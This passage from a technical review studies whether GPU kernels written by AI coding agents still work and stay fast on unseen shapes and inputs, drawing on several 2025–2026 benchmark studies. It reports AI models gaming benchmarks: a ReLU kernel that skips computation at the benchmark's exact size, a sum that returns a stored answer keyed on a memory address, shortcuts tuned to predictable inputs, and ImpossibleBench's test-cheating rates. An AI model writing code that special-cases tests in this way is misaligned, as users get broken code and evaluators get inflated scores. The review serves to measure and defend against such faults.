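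The other wrong kernel, which had a visible speedup of 10.6, draws random samples from a probability distribution. Opus wrote a version of the code with the number of dimensions fixed in advance, which let the compiler simplify the loops. In one round this made the eight-dimensional case eight times as fast. Opus then made versions for 8, 16 and 32 dimensions and used the 32-dimension version for any other number. When the data has 24 dimensions, the kernel processes 32 entries instead of 24 and returns samples with the wrong statistical spread, without an error message.

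GPT-5.5 also branched on the number of dimensions, but it included a version for 24 dimensions and a general one for everything else. Gemini kept a general version too. Their held-out speedups were 18.6x and 17.6x, well above their visible speedups, so branching was not the reason Opus's kernel broke.

### Methods that suited the visible data

The bucket-scatter task sorts points on an elliptic curve into buckets and adds up the points in each bucket. The points spread evenly in the visible configurations, but about 38% of them fall into one bucket in the held-out configuration. Gemini's kernel assigns each bucket to a single thread, so one thread has to add up all the points in the crowded bucket. Opus's kernel collects each bucket's points in a list sized for evenly spread data, so the crowded bucket overflows its list and triggers a slow fallback. This explains why both kernels lost most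 of their speedup in the earlier comparison.

This kind of failure can also be visible during the search. On the Ising model, Opus's final kernel ran at 0.96 times the original's speed on both of the larger visible grids. The search kept it because a gain on the smallest grid raised the geometric mean. On the held-out grid, which is between the two larger ones in size, it ran at 0.94 times the original's speed. Rejecting any kernel slower than the original on a visible configuration would have ruled this one out.

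The two remaining failures, in the number-theoretic transform and the wave simulation, are the cases described earlier that left no room for improvement. They count towards the 30% but are not evidence of overfitting.

### The wins that transferred

The other 37 wins (70%) transferred. By Gallego's published figures, 24 of them kept at least 90% of their visible speedup, and some did better on the held-out configuration. In an elliptic-curve task, the held-out configuration uses a different curve and prime. Opus's kernel reads the prime and a related constant from its input and has no special case for either curve. Its speedup was 2.70 on the visible configurations and 2.71 on the held-out one. Opus's kernel for chains of hashes had speedups of 17.3 and 17.5. Such a search therefore does not usually produce kernels specialised to the visible cases, even when the model receives detailed feedback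 and the prompt states how the score is calculated.

A kernel can count as a transfer and still lose much of its speedup. Four of the 37 kernels lost more than half of their visible speedup, including Opus's lookup-proof kernel, which fell from 44.0 to 4.80. That kernel is still much faster than the original, and a user would much prefer it to one whose speedup stayed at 1.10.

The results do not establish which model generalises best. In Metal-Sci, all six of Gemini's wins transferred, and Gallego called it the most robust of the three models. In Metal-ZK, four of Gemini's eleven wins failed to transfer, the most of the three. Across both suites, six of Opus's 19 wins failed to transfer, compared with six of GPT-5.5's 17 and four of Gemini's 17.

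### Removing the leaked values

Four winning kernels each contained code for a held-out value that the task description had named. All four passed the held-out test, with speedups from 4.08 to 16.3. Excluding them would raise the failure rate to 16 of 49, or 33%.

In the leak experiment, Gallego ran a new search for each model on each of the three affected tasks, with and without the leaked value in the description. With the value included, four of the nine winning kernels had a special branch for it. When it was deleted, the same four pairs of model and task produced no such branch. GPT-5.5's branch for a standard hash width, which it wrote without any leak, did no harm because GPT-5.5 tuned every width and its kernel transferred.

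The leaks had much less effect on the number of kernels that passed. Seven of nine passed with the leaks and eight of nine without them. On the Kyber task, GPT-5.5's speedup fell from 2.31 to 0.68 when the leak was removed, which Gallego treats as proof that the leak had hidden a failure to generalise. But the other two models improved on the same task. Opus went from a wrong result to a speedup of 2.29 and Gemini from 0.54 to 2.17, although neither had written a branch for the leaked value. Each condition had only one search, so GPT-5.5's fall could also be chance. The experiment gives good evidence that leaks cause special branches, but only weak evidence that the branches changed which kernels passed.

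### How far one search can be trusted

Gallego also repeated three of Opus's Metal-ZK searches, changing only the model's random choices. The hash-chain kernel transferred again, with a speedup of 17.6 on both kinds of configuration. The sumcheck kernel failed again with almost the same held-out speedup, 0.89, but for a different reason. This time Opus wrote no branch for d = 2 and instead optimised multiplication only for the visible prime, as Gemini had done in the original experiment. In the third search, on carry-less multiplication, all ten new kernels were correct but slower than the starting one, so there was no speedup to transfer. The study's most striking failure, the one without a branch, did not recur.

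Gallego concludes that the shortcut varies from search to search but the failure to transfer does not. Three searches are too few to support that, and the leak experiment is evidence against it. Half of the searches in that experiment used the original task descriptions, so they count as nine further repeats. All nine corresponding kernels had transferred in the main study, but two of the Kyber kernels failed to transfer in the repeats. Across all twelve repeats, nine had the same outcome as the original search and three did not.

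Other studies of such searches suggest the same caution. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) found that repeating a successful step with the same prompt almost never reproduces the same program but usually recovers much of its score. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, compared three search strategies on five tasks. On one task, the strategy that looked worst after a single run was the best after forty. Repeating runs is practical when each one needs few resources. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Lineage Is Memory*, used a similar loop to improve prompts and small programs, also with a held-out test at the end. They ran every condition ten times, for 1,750 runs in all.

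The experiments are also limited to one chip and one held-out configuration per task. Register spilling depends on how much fast storage a chip has, so the carry-less multiplication kernel might do better on another GPU. A kernel that passes at one new size may fail at another. But the general pattern appears outside Apple's hardware too. In *MOSAIC (2026)*, a study of automated processor design, designs from two earlier search methods lost 9 to 14 points on workloads the search had not used.

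### Prompt rules and code checks

The task descriptions required general code that reads values such as sizes and primes from its input. The sumcheck description also prohibited hard-coding those values. Opus's kernel meets this rule because it reads d from its input before branching on it. Gallego concludes that such rules do not help, because a model can satisfy the wording while defeating the purpose.

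That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. The rule restricted how the code obtained its values. A kernel had to give correct results for every permitted value, but it could be slow for some of them without breaking the instructions. The prompts also told the models that their score was the average over the test sizes. Gallego did not try a prompt saying that the final test would time the kernel on other values.

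Results from another kind of coding task suggest that a prompt's wording can matter a great deal. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests for programming problems to contradict the written instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. On a set of short problems, a strict prompt telling the model to stop and report faulty tests cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. On a harder set based on real software projects, a stricter prompt reduced it only from 66% to 54%. Blocking changes to the test files did not stop models from writing code that special-cased the tests. Hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating, but the models also solved fewer of the unaltered problems.

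Reading the code is another safeguard that takes little effort. Gallego reports that a simple text search for branches on configuration values finds every winning kernel with an explicit special case. The search also flags harmless code, such as GPT-5.5's sampling kernel, which has separate versions for four dimensions. It cannot detect the spilled registers in the carry-less multiplication kernel, which has no new branch, or show that the constant in Gemini's lookup proof is wrong.

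Benchmarks that guard against outright cheating therefore combine several methods. *SOL-ExecBench (2026)* has a language model read every submission before it runs, and moves the data to new memory addresses between timings so that a program can't use an address to recognise an input and return a stored answer. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness (2026)* describes a system that warns the agent in its prompt not to take shortcuts, but relies on automatic checks to reject invalid code. These defences target programs that skip the calculation. Most of Gallego's failed kernels were correct but too slow, and a held-out test that checked only correctness would have passed 14 of the 16.

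### Whether to call it gaming

Gallego describes the failures as gaming without an attacker and argues that selection on the visible score is enough to produce them. The models did use information about which cases counted. When GPT-5.5 wrote a special path for one grid width, it explained that "the benchmark sizes are already known". But its instructions were to raise the score on those sizes, and a programmer with the same instructions might well have done this too. The study also has no comparison group of kernels written without repeated selection, so it can't separate the effect of the search from the way the models usually write kernels.

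SPEC, an industry group that publishes processor benchmarks, has rules for judging such code without knowing anyone's intent. It bans "benchmark specials", optimisations tuned so narrowly to its tests that they would not reasonably apply to independently written programs. One way to clear an optimisation is to show that it makes at least one such program more than 1.75% faster. Human engineers have broken these rules too. ServeTheHome reported that SPEC had added a warning to more than 2,000 published results because Intel's compiler used prior knowledge of one benchmark's code and data.

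By this standard, Opus's branch for d = 2 would probably be acceptable, because it helps anyone who runs sumcheck with two tables. Gemini's branch for SHAKE128 is harder to defend, because it runs only for a 32-byte message and a 256-byte output, the combination used in the held-out test.

"Overfitting" is a better word for most of these failures because it describes the result without implying a motive. Even by Gallego's grading, only 11 of the 53 wins (21%) failed because of code tied to particular configurations. Evidence of intent would require a different experiment, such as one that told the model other values mattered equally and checked whether it still neglected them.

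## Re-testing finished programs on unseen shapes and inputs

Gallego's study covered 22 tasks with one held-out configuration each. Larger studies re-test thousands of finished programs. Some change the shape of the input, while others keep the shape and change the numbers in it. The two kinds of test catch different faults, and neither shows whether the baseline was too slow.

### New shapes for 196 tasks

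In AgentKernelArena (May 2026), Younesian and colleagues tested three commercial coding agents: Cursor Agent, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They ran the agents with different models, for eight agent–model pairs in total, and each pair attempted all 196 tasks three times on an AMD MI300X GPU. Agents had an hour per task and were told to write up to three versions of the kernel. The researchers then ran each finished kernel and the program it replaced on eight unseen configurations that a separate model run had proposed.

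| Task | Number of tasks | Correct on visible configurations | Conditional correctness on unseen ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up a HIP kernel | 24 | 95.8–100% | 93.6–100% |
| Speed up a Triton kernel | 148 | 97.7–100% | 90.9–99.4% |
| Write a HIP kernel from PyTorch code | 24 | 69.4–100% | 59.7–90.3% |

Each range runs from the worst pair to the best. Kernels usually still worked on new shapes when the agent had started from a working kernel, but less often when it had written one from scratch.

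Several of the failures came from a size that the agent had copied from the visible shapes. Opus 4.7, working in Cursor, wrote a feed-forward layer that ran 9.6 times as fast as PyTorch on the visible shapes. The layer reserved memory for only 32 rows, so it stopped with an error when a new input had 64. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 sped up a recurrent form of attention with a kernel that passed every visible test, but on one new shape its output was wrong by as much as 4.70, without any warning.

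Younesian and colleagues conclude that correctness drops by up to 40% on unseen configurations when agents write kernels from scratch, but most of the failures behind that figure were kernels that never compiled. The figure comes from the lowest result in the table, 59.7%, for Cursor running GPT-5.4, which produced 72 kernels in three runs of 24 tasks. Twenty-two of them never compiled, mostly because they lacked the code that lets Python load them. The published percentages correspond to 50 kernels that worked on the visible configurations and 43 that worked on the unseen ones, so seven of the 50 working kernels, or 14%, failed on new shapes.

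Codex running GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest, at 90.3%. All 72 of its kernels worked on the visible configurations and 65 worked on the unseen ones, so seven also failed here. Younesian and colleagues suggest that models prone to compilation errors are also more likely to hard-code shapes, because the rankings for the two problems look alike. A simpler explanation is that the ranking for hard-coding counts the compilation errors again.

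Writing from scratch still looks riskier after this correction. Its best result is about 90% (an appendix gives 92%, for Cursor with Opus 4.6), which is below the worst result for speeding up existing HIP kernels, 93.6%. But the difference is much smaller than the headline figure suggests, and each HIP category has only 24 tasks.

### Why a working kernel is a safer start

The two HIP categories use the same 24 operators, so the operators can't explain the difference. A working kernel usually takes the input's dimensions as arguments and has code for partly filled blocks, and an agent can change how the kernel reads memory without touching those parts. A PyTorch program contains no buffer sizes, thread blocks or loop limits, so the agent has to choose them, and the visible shapes are its main evidence of what sizes to expect.

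Starting from working code does not entirely remove the risk. The kernel described earlier that failed at 37 channels came from the category in which agents start with a HIP kernel, and the agent had added the limit itself.

The comparison also favours existing kernels because of how conditional correctness is calculated. If an original HIP kernel cannot handle an unseen shape, the calculation excludes that task. PyTorch accepts almost any valid shape, so few tasks are excluded when it is the original. Kernels written from scratch therefore have to meet a stricter standard. Testing both groups on the same configurations, with PyTorch as the reference for both, would remove this difference.

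Younesian and colleagues credit the Triton results to the language, in which programmers work with whole blocks of data. That may well help, but 118 of the 148 starting kernels came from vLLM, which has to serve many models and request sizes, so these kernels were probably general already. The agents also changed the kernels' speed very little, with geometric mean speedups on the visible shapes ranging from 1.01 to 1.31. The pair with the highest conditional correctness, Cursor with GPT-5.3-Codex at 99.4%, had a geometric mean speedup of only 1.04. A kernel that has barely changed will usually work wherever the original did. Results for only those kernels that became much faster would be better evidence about the language.

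### Why some kernels did better on new shapes

Where both programs passed, speedups often rose on the unseen configurations. For HIP kernels, the mean speedup was 23% higher for Cursor with Opus 4.7 and 21% higher for Cursor with GPT-5.4. For Triton kernels, it changed by less than 10% for every pair.

Younesian and colleagues attribute the rise to "latent parallelism", meaning that some new inputs give the GPU more work to do at once and the optimised kernel can already take advantage of this. They did not test this explanation, but simple arithmetic makes it plausible. Suppose that starting any kernel takes 5 microseconds, and that on a small input the old kernel then calculates for 5 microseconds and the new one for 1. The total times are 10 and 6 microseconds, a speedup of 1.7. On an input ten times as large, the totals are 55 and 15, a speedup of 3.7. The new kernel calculates five times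 as fast as the old one on both inputs, but the starting time is a smaller share of the total on the large input.

Survivor bias could produce the same rise, since the average excludes tasks with a failure. If larger inputs are the cause instead, speedups should rise in the scale-up configurations and fall in the scale-down ones. The researchers labelled every configuration by category, so their data could distinguish the two explanations, but they report speedups only as averages over all eight configurations.

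### Five shapes per task

A smaller shape test gave similar results. In *TritonRL*, Woo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with 8 billion parameters to write Triton kernels. They tested it on KernelBench's standard shapes and then on a version with five different shapes for each task. The table gives the results for the 100 single-operation tasks.

| Measure | Standard shapes | Five shapes per task |
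|---|---|---|
| Correct, one attempt | 44% | 37% |
| Correct, at least one of ten attempts | 78% | 75% |
| Correct and faster than PyTorch, one attempt | 19% | 12% |
| Correct and faster than PyTorch, at least one of ten attempts | 36% | 33% |

The loss is larger with one attempt than with ten. Ten attempts give the model more chances to write something that works, so the ten-attempt score measures its best performance rather than its reliability.

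Woo and colleagues probably had the model write new code for each shape rather than re-testing finished kernels, since they count each combination of task and shape as a separate evaluation, 500 in all. If so, the results show that the new shapes are slightly harder for the model to program for, but not how often a kernel written for one shape works on another.

Woo and colleagues also trained versions of the model on tasks with up to five shapes each. They report that this training helped on the five-shape test when the model had one or five attempts, but that the advantage shrank or reversed with ten. On the standard shapes, the training raised correctness with ten attempts from 76% to 88% for one version of the model and left another at 78%. Varied training shapes may help, but the effect seems to depend on the model's earlier training.

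Leaderboard results can also be hard to interpret because a first-place rank shows that no competitor did better, but not how much of a lead on public cases remains on other cases. *ForgeKernel* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes kernels for NVIDIA and Huawei Ascend chips. On eight operators from CANN-Bench, a benchmark for Ascend, its kernels led the best public entry for each operator by a geometric mean of 25.1%. That comparison used the benchmark's public cases, so it does not show whether the lead holds on others. The system's submission also came first on the full suite, and by 30 October 2026 its entries led all three leaderboards of the benchmark's second version.

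The NVIDIA results of Chen and colleagues have a similar limit. They cover 27 operators in 29 configurations, so nearly every operator appears in only one. The main results use the best optimisation run for each. The system matched or beat expert-written or competing kernels on 25 of the 29, which is strong evidence that it can specialise. A user with other shapes would have to re-test the kernels or run the system on those shapes.

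### The same shapes with different numbers

*KernelBench-Verified* (July 2026), by researchers mostly at Meta, instead kept KernelBench's shapes and changed the input values. The researchers ran each program on the original random inputs, then on the same inputs multiplied by 3, multiplied by 0.01, and with their signs reversed. A program that failed on any of these counted as incorrect. They timed programs only on the original inputs.

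They also replaced the baseline with PyTorch running in TF32, a faster mode available on NVIDIA's chips since the A100. TF32 rounds 32-bit numbers before multiplying them and uses hardware built for matrix products. PyTorch multiplies matrices of these numbers at full precision by default, but one line of code turns TF32 on. The researchers argue that many users already do this, so a kernel should have to beat that speed.

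Seven models each had five attempts at every task, without feedback, and the fastest correct attempt counted. To separate the effects of the two changes, the researchers scored the programs under all four combinations of old or new baseline and old or new inputs. These are the geometric mean speedups for GPT-5.5, the best of the seven.

| | Old baseline, old inputs | With one change | With both changes |
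|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (single operations) | 1.37 | 1.17 (new inputs) | 0.90 |
| Level 2 (short sequences) | 1.67 | 0.88 (new baseline) | 0.85 |

At Level 2, the new baseline cut the speedup by 47%, and the new inputs cut what was left by only 3%. At Level 1, the new inputs cut the speedup by 15%, and the new baseline cut it by a further 23%. Across all tasks, GPT-5.5's mean speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so on average its kernels were slower than PyTorch with TF32 switched on.

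The two changes mostly affect different tasks, because TF32 speeds up only matrix products and convolutions. The new inputs exposed a faulty kernel from at least one model on 26 of the 100 Level 1 tasks and on seven Level 2 tasks.

The most extreme case was GPT-5.5's program for ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. KernelBench's random inputs for this task all lie between 0 and 1, so the correct output is the same as the input. When an input had the benchmark's exact dimensions, 4,096 by 393,216, the program returned it without computing anything, which gave a 374x speedup. For all other dimensions, it ran a proper ReLU kernel. By a rough calculation, this program raised GPT-5.5's Level 1 average by about 6% compared with what a kernel that only matched PyTorch's speed would have given.

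Reversing the signs exposed this. Timing the program on a new shape would also have exposed it, because the speedup would have fallen from 374 to whatever the proper kernel could achieve. A correctness test on new shapes would have missed it, because the program gives correct results on every other shape.

The new inputs also exposed honest mistakes. Normalisation needs the variance of a group of numbers, which GPT-5.5's code calculated in one pass as the average of the squares minus the square of the average. This formula is correct in exact arithmetic, but on a computer it can subtract two large, nearly equal numbers, and the result then loses most of its accurate digits. The error was below 0.0001 on the original inputs, but it rose to 0.236 when the inputs were three times as large and to 0.089 when they were a hundredth of the original size.

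*KernelBench-Verified* deliberately does not vary shapes, because fixed dimensions let the compiler produce faster code. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a loop over exactly 64 channels, which the compiler could unroll completely, and the kernel ran 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch. Two AI judges called this cheating, but the researchers rightly overruled them, since KernelBench prescribes the shape. However, the kernel silently ignores any channels beyond 64. Checking the number of channels before the loop would have taken almost no time and produced an error message instead of a wrong answer.

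### What held-out cases cannot reveal about the baseline

Much of the overstatement in these scores comes from a slow baseline, and testing on held-out shapes can't expose it because the baseline is slow on them too. If a fairer baseline ran c times as fast on every configuration, every speedup would shrink by a factor of c, but the generalisation gap would stay the same because c cancels out of its formula.

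A set of kernels could score 1.67 on both visible and held-out shapes, a gap of zero, and still be slower than a well-configured PyTorch on every shape. In practice c varies with the shape, but a small gap is never evidence that the speedup is worth having. The choice of baseline can matter even more in other benchmarks. On the 40 loop kernels of Budanaz and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B had a mean speedup of 3.2 on a CPU and 52.6 on a GPU when it wrote in HIP. Both speedups are measured against a baseline that runs on the CPU, so much of the GPU speedup comes from the change of hardware.

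TF32 is a debatable baseline because it is less precise than the 32-bit arithmetic in the task, and some users keep it off for that reason. The result also depends heavily on the number format. When the researchers asked for kernels in a 16-bit format, for which PyTorch uses the matrix hardware by default, GPT-5.5's mean speedup at Level 2 was 1.63. They explain that matrix products take less time in this format, so combining the smaller operations around them saves a larger share of the total time.

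One of their examples suggests another cause. On a task that chains a matrix product with four small operations, GPT-5.5's kernel had a speedup of 1.70 in the 16-bit format but only 0.21 with 32-bit numbers. A kernel that leaves the matrix product to NVIDIA's library and saves a little time elsewhere should score about 1. The much lower score suggests that GPT-5.5's matrix product ran without TF32 while the baseline's used it. If that happened often, adding one line to the generated programs would recover much of the loss, and 0.88 would understate what the model could do for a user who knew about the setting.

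The models in this study also got no feedback between attempts, so hidden inputs might lower scores by more than the 3% to 15% seen here when agents do get feedback. The researchers warn that an agent told which hidden input it had failed could patch that case without fixing the underlying fault.

### Stored answers and predictable inputs

Budanaz and colleagues show how large the effect can be when an agent does have feedback. They deliberately weakened their own rules and timed programs repeatedly on the same input. Asked to add up a list of numbers, Qwen3.8-27B wrote a program that stored its answer and returned it if the list had the same memory address and a few sampled entries matched. The program's speedup was 5,309x on the fixed input and 20x on new ones.

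A speedup of 20 is still very good, so the agent had written a fast sum as well as the shortcut. The stored answer is also dangerous outside the benchmark, because if a user changes an entry that the program does not sample and then calls it again, the program will return the old sum. Under the normal rules, the timed runs cycle through several inputs, so a stored answer from the previous run fails.

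Re-testing on new random inputs is not enough if they all share a pattern. In one task, programs had to find the first number above a threshold, and the only match always lay in the same stretch of the list. Seven of Qwen3.8-27B's 12 final programs searched that stretch first, as did five of Kimi-K2.7's nine, but none of OSS-120B's 15 did. All of these agents could read the input generator, so access to it did not lead every model to the shortcut.

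Budanaz and colleagues then re-tested 84 programs for this task with a hidden generator that always included an earlier match. Of these, 35 failed, 33 of them because of that match. In later runs that used the hidden generator from the start, all seven programs were correct, with speedups between 2.6 and 56. The models could therefore write fast, correct code for this task when the shortcut would have failed the tests.

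### How much passing a test proves

Testing a program on many randomly generated inputs is called fuzzing. If a program passes n independent random tests, its failure rate on inputs from the same source could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

A program that passes all five of KernelBench's random draws could still fail on up to 45% of inputs, at 95% confidence, even at the one fixed shape tested. Passing eight random tests lowers that limit to 31%, and it takes about 300 to lower it to 1%. These limits don't apply to hand-picked cases such as AgentKernelArena's eight configurations, which are deliberately awkward and so probably expose more faults than eight random ones would. Even 300 random tests would have only about a 7% chance of catching a fault that occurs at just one width in 4,000.

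Published re-tests confirm that small sets of inputs miss many errors. *KernelBench-Verified* cites an earlier survey of agent benchmarks in which Zhu and colleagues used a language model to write extra test cases. They found that KernelBench had overestimated correctness on single operations by 31%.

More random inputs don't help if the effect of a fault averages out in all of them. In one KernelBench task, a program compares a square table of predictions with a list of targets and returns a single average. Kimi K2.6's program matched the targets to the rows of the table instead of the columns. Because the table has about a billion random entries, the program's average was almost identical to the correct one, and it passed all four kinds of input in *KernelBench-Verified* with a speedup of 8.3. A table whose columns differed in some regular way would have exposed the mistake, but someone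 has to think of such a test or read the code. The researchers found this mistake by reading the code.

A kernel may add numbers in a different order from the original, so the two results rarely match exactly. The check therefore has to allow a small error, which can also let wrong answers through. To measure how often this happens, Budanaz and colleagues damaged the correct output of every kernel in 17 ways and ran their own check on the results. It accepted up to 2.1% of the damaged outputs for loop kernels and 7.0% for scientific ones. Adding a limit on the total error across the whole output lowered the figure for scientific kernels to at most 3.2%. Tightening the tolerance instead can reject good kernels. When *KernelBench-Verified* made its tolerance ten times as strict, GPT-5.5's correctness on single operations fell from 99% to 83%. Its mean speedup rose from 0.90 to 1.25, because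 the stricter check mainly removed slow kernels that add up many numbers.

### Proving a kernel correct

The alternative to testing more inputs is to prove that a kernel is correct for all of them. This means writing an exact definition of the operation and the inputs it must accept, then a proof that the code always produces the defined result. A computer checks each step of the proof, which has to cover every width, including those that leave a tile partly filled.

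A proof would expose several of the faults above. The feed-forward layer with memory for 32 rows could be proved correct only if its definition limited inputs to 32 rows, and users could then see that limit. The proof would fail for the ReLU program because the definition includes negative numbers. It would also fail for the program that confused rows with columns, however closely the averages agreed.

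A proof shows only that a program meets a chosen definition of correctness, and that definition is difficult to write for numerical code. The simplest definition treats numbers as exact, but GPT-5.5's variance formula meets it because the formula is correct in exact arithmetic. Ruling the formula out requires a proof that the rounding error stays within a limit for all permitted inputs. Such proofs are much harder and need a stated bound on the size of the inputs. A proof about the source code also applies to the running program only if the compiler and the chip meet their specifications.

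A proof of correctness doesn't show that a program is fast. The slow fallback routines in Gallego's study gave correct results, so they would have passed a correctness check by proof. In principle, one could also prove a limit on how many operations a kernel performs, but its running time depends on the caches, the registers and how much of the chip is busy, so it still has to be measured on each shape and machine.

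Speed can also depend on the numbers in the input. In one KernelBench task, a program multiplies the entries of a row together and records the running product at each step. GPT-5.5's kernel stops as soon as the product reaches zero, because the rest of the row must then be zero. *KernelBench-Verified* classes this as a cheat, but the result is correct for ordinary finite numbers, and a proof would confirm that. The measured speedup of 4.3, however, depends on the benchmark's entries, which lie between 0 and 1. Within about 150 steps, the product becomes too small for the computer to represent, and the kernel skips the rest of the row's 32,768 steps. If the entries were all close to 1, a single thread would have to work through nearly the whole row, and the kernel might well be slower than PyTorch.

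## Comparing the same agents across operator families and codebases

Re-tests and proofs apply to programs that an agent has already finished. To test whether the agent itself can handle other kinds of work, researchers can run it unchanged on several task families or codebases and compare the results. This avoids training a new agent for every split, but the scores are easy to misread.

### Why the order of agents matters more than their scores

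Suppose agent A solves 80% of a benchmark's matrix-product tasks and 40% of its sorting tasks. Sorting may be harder to program, or A's training may have covered matrix products more thoroughly. A's two scores aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

A second agent helps. If agent B scores 60% and 30%, both agents did worse on sorting, and A's drop needs no special explanation. If B scores 60% and 55%, difficulty alone can't account for the results, because it should have hurt B too. To put this more exactly, suppose that each agent a has a single level of skill, θ, and that each family f turns skill into an expected score along its own rising curve:

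$$\text{score}_{a,f} = g_f(\theta_a)$$

The curve of score against general skill is low for a hard family and may flatten out near 100% for an easy one, but as long as it rises, the less skilled agent never comes out ahead. If two agents' ranking really does reverse between families, they can't differ only in one general skill. A change in the size of the gap is weaker evidence, since the gap also shrinks when both agents approach 100%.

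The scoring rule has to stay the same as well. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) covers three benchmarks in which agents speed up whole repositories, and reports that the ranking of public submissions depends strongly on the scoring rule. Two benchmarks with different rules could therefore rank the same agents differently even if their tasks were similar.

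In a typical result, *PerfAgent* (2026) reports that the same agents succeeded much less often on one repository benchmark, GSO, than on another, SWE-fficiency-Lite. The paper attributes this to GSO's hidden performance tests, on which a change tuned to the provided workload may bring no speedup. That is plausible, but the two benchmarks also contain different tasks, which could explain the gap. Timing the same finished changes on both the provided and the hidden workloads would show whether the hidden tests are responsible.

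### Operators from three sources

In July 2026, Zang and colleagues published results for 21 combinations of model and method on the 210 operators described earlier, which come from PyTorch's ATen library, vLLM and NVIDIA's cuBLAS. Eight combinations sampled code from a model without feedback, and the other 13 were agents that could test and revise their code. All 21 were run on an NVIDIA A100, with up to 30 minutes per operator. A later section covers the team's tests of the ATen operators on other makers' chips.

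A kernel had to pass every test for its operator. Softmax, for example, had 18 tests, covering three shapes, three number formats and two directions. The agents could run the tests while they worked, so the scores measure how well agents handle different operators but not how their kernels perform on held-out shapes.

The table gives the share of operators solved and, after the slash, the geometric mean speedup on those operators.

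| Model | Scaffold | ATen (110) | vLLM (50) | cuBLAS (50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 92% / 0.86 | 68% / 1.02 | 94% / 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | OpenCode | 90% / 0.84 | 58% / 1.35 | 96% / 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | AKO4all | 91% / 1.00 | 64% / 1.62 | 84% / 0.61 |
| GLM-5.0 | Claude Code | 72% / 0.88 | 52% / 1.23 | 72% / 0.53 |
| GLM-5.0 | OpenCode | 87% / 0.75 | 46% / 1.23 | 54% / 0.46 |
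| Qwen3.5-27b | Claude Code | 80% / 0.68 | 38% / 1.17 | 48% / 0.50 |
| Qwen3.5-27b | OpenCode | 58% / 0.75 | 44% / 1.31 | 52% / 0.58 |
| MiniMax M-2.5 | Claude Code | 69% / 0.78 | 26% / 0.46 | 26% / 0.58 |
| MiniMax M-2.5 | OpenCode | 50% / 0.77 | 26% / 0.44 | 36% / 0.42 |
| Median of all 21 | | 63% / 0.83 | 26% / 1.24 | 36% / 0.53 |

Which source looks hardest depends on whether you measure correctness or speed. In 20 of the 21 combinations, correctness was lower on vLLM than on ATen. An agent working on a vLLM operator sees only the short Python wrapper that calls it and has to work out what the hidden code does. But the vLLM kernels that worked were usually fast. On cuBLAS, the best agents solved nearly everything because the operators are standard mathematical routines, but their kernels ran at about half the speed of NVIDIA's own.

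Zang and colleagues tested Claude Code and OpenCode, each with Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.0. All four combinations solved 68% of the ATen operators, 36% of the vLLM ones and 42% of the cuBLAS ones. All four failed on the same 20 of the 210 operators, 13 of which came from vLLM. The unsolved operators include both versions of paged attention, which reads a language model's stored context from scattered blocks of memory.

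Success on one source partly predicts success on another. A rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order through 0 for no relation to −1 for the reverse order. Based on the published percentages, the rank correlation in correctness across the 13 agents is about 0.74 between ATen and vLLM, 0.76 between ATen and cuBLAS, and 0.92 between vLLM and cuBLAS. Much of this agreement comes from the three agents running Opus 4.6, which took the top three places on every source. Among the other ten, the two correlations with ATen fall to about 0.4 and 0.5, while the one between vLLM and cuBLAS stays near 0.9. PyTorch's ATen operators, which most kernel benchmarks use, were therefore the least predictive of how the weaker agents would rank on other sources, although ten agents built on three models are a small sample.

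Some agents ranked differently on different operator families. With GLM-5.0, OpenCode solved 96 ATen operators to Claude Code's 79, but only 27 cuBLAS operators to Claude Code's 36. OpenCode solved 20 ATen operators that Claude Code missed, and Claude Code solved 3 that OpenCode missed. On cuBLAS, those counts were 7 and 16. If the two scaffolds were equally good, a split at least as uneven as the one on ATen would occur about once in 2,000 comparisons, and one at least as uneven as the one on cuBLAS about once in 11. OpenCode's lead on ATen is therefore very unlikely to be luck, but its deficit on cuBLAS might be, especially since many cuBLAS tasks are variants of one operation.

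With GLM-5.0, which scaffold produced faster kernels depended on the source. OpenCode's kernels ran at 0.84 times the speed of Claude Code's on the 76 ATen operators that both scaffolds solved (95% interval 0.71 to 0.98), but at 1.33 times the speed on the 18 vLLM operators that both solved (1.07 to 1.73). With Opus 4.6, the two scaffolds' speeds were indistinguishable on every source. Zang and colleagues conclude only that a scaffold's effect can depend on the source.

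The sharpest contrast is between two models run without a scaffold. Given one attempt, Opus 4.6 solved 68% of the cuBLAS operators, 39% of the ATen operators and 20% of the vLLM operators. GPT-5.4 had the opposite order, with 12%, 21% and 30%. With five attempts, Opus was still far ahead on cuBLAS (74% to 20%) and GPT-5.4 was still ahead on vLLM (38% to 28%). The vLLM lead is only five operators in each case, so it could be due to chance, but the order of difficulty still differs between the two models. A simple fault may explain the difference. GLM-5.0, for example, often reached the output length limit before finishing its code, and a fault like that can affect one source more than another.

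### A reversal between two codebases

*ISO-Bench* (Nangia, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on whole codebases instead of single operators. Its 54 tasks came from past improvements to two programs for serving language models, 39 from vLLM and 15 from SGLang. For each task, the agent received the code from before the improvement, a description of the bottleneck and two hours to fix it. The researchers then timed the agent's version against the human engineer's on an H100.

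An agent succeeded if its version was no more than 5% slower than the human one and a language model judged that the agent had changed the relevant code. The second condition guards against lucky or broken changes. TRAE, an open-source scaffold from ByteDance, once matched the human speedup by fixing array dimensions in an unrelated layer, and the served model's accuracy fell from 32% to 0%.

| Agent | vLLM (39 tasks) | SGLang (15 tasks) | vLLM, speed only | SGLang, speed only |
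|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18 | 4 | 22 | 7 |
| TRAE with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 12 |
| Codex CLI with GPT-5 | 8 | 12 | 13 | 12 |
| TRAE with GPT-5 | 7 | 13 | 8 | 13 |

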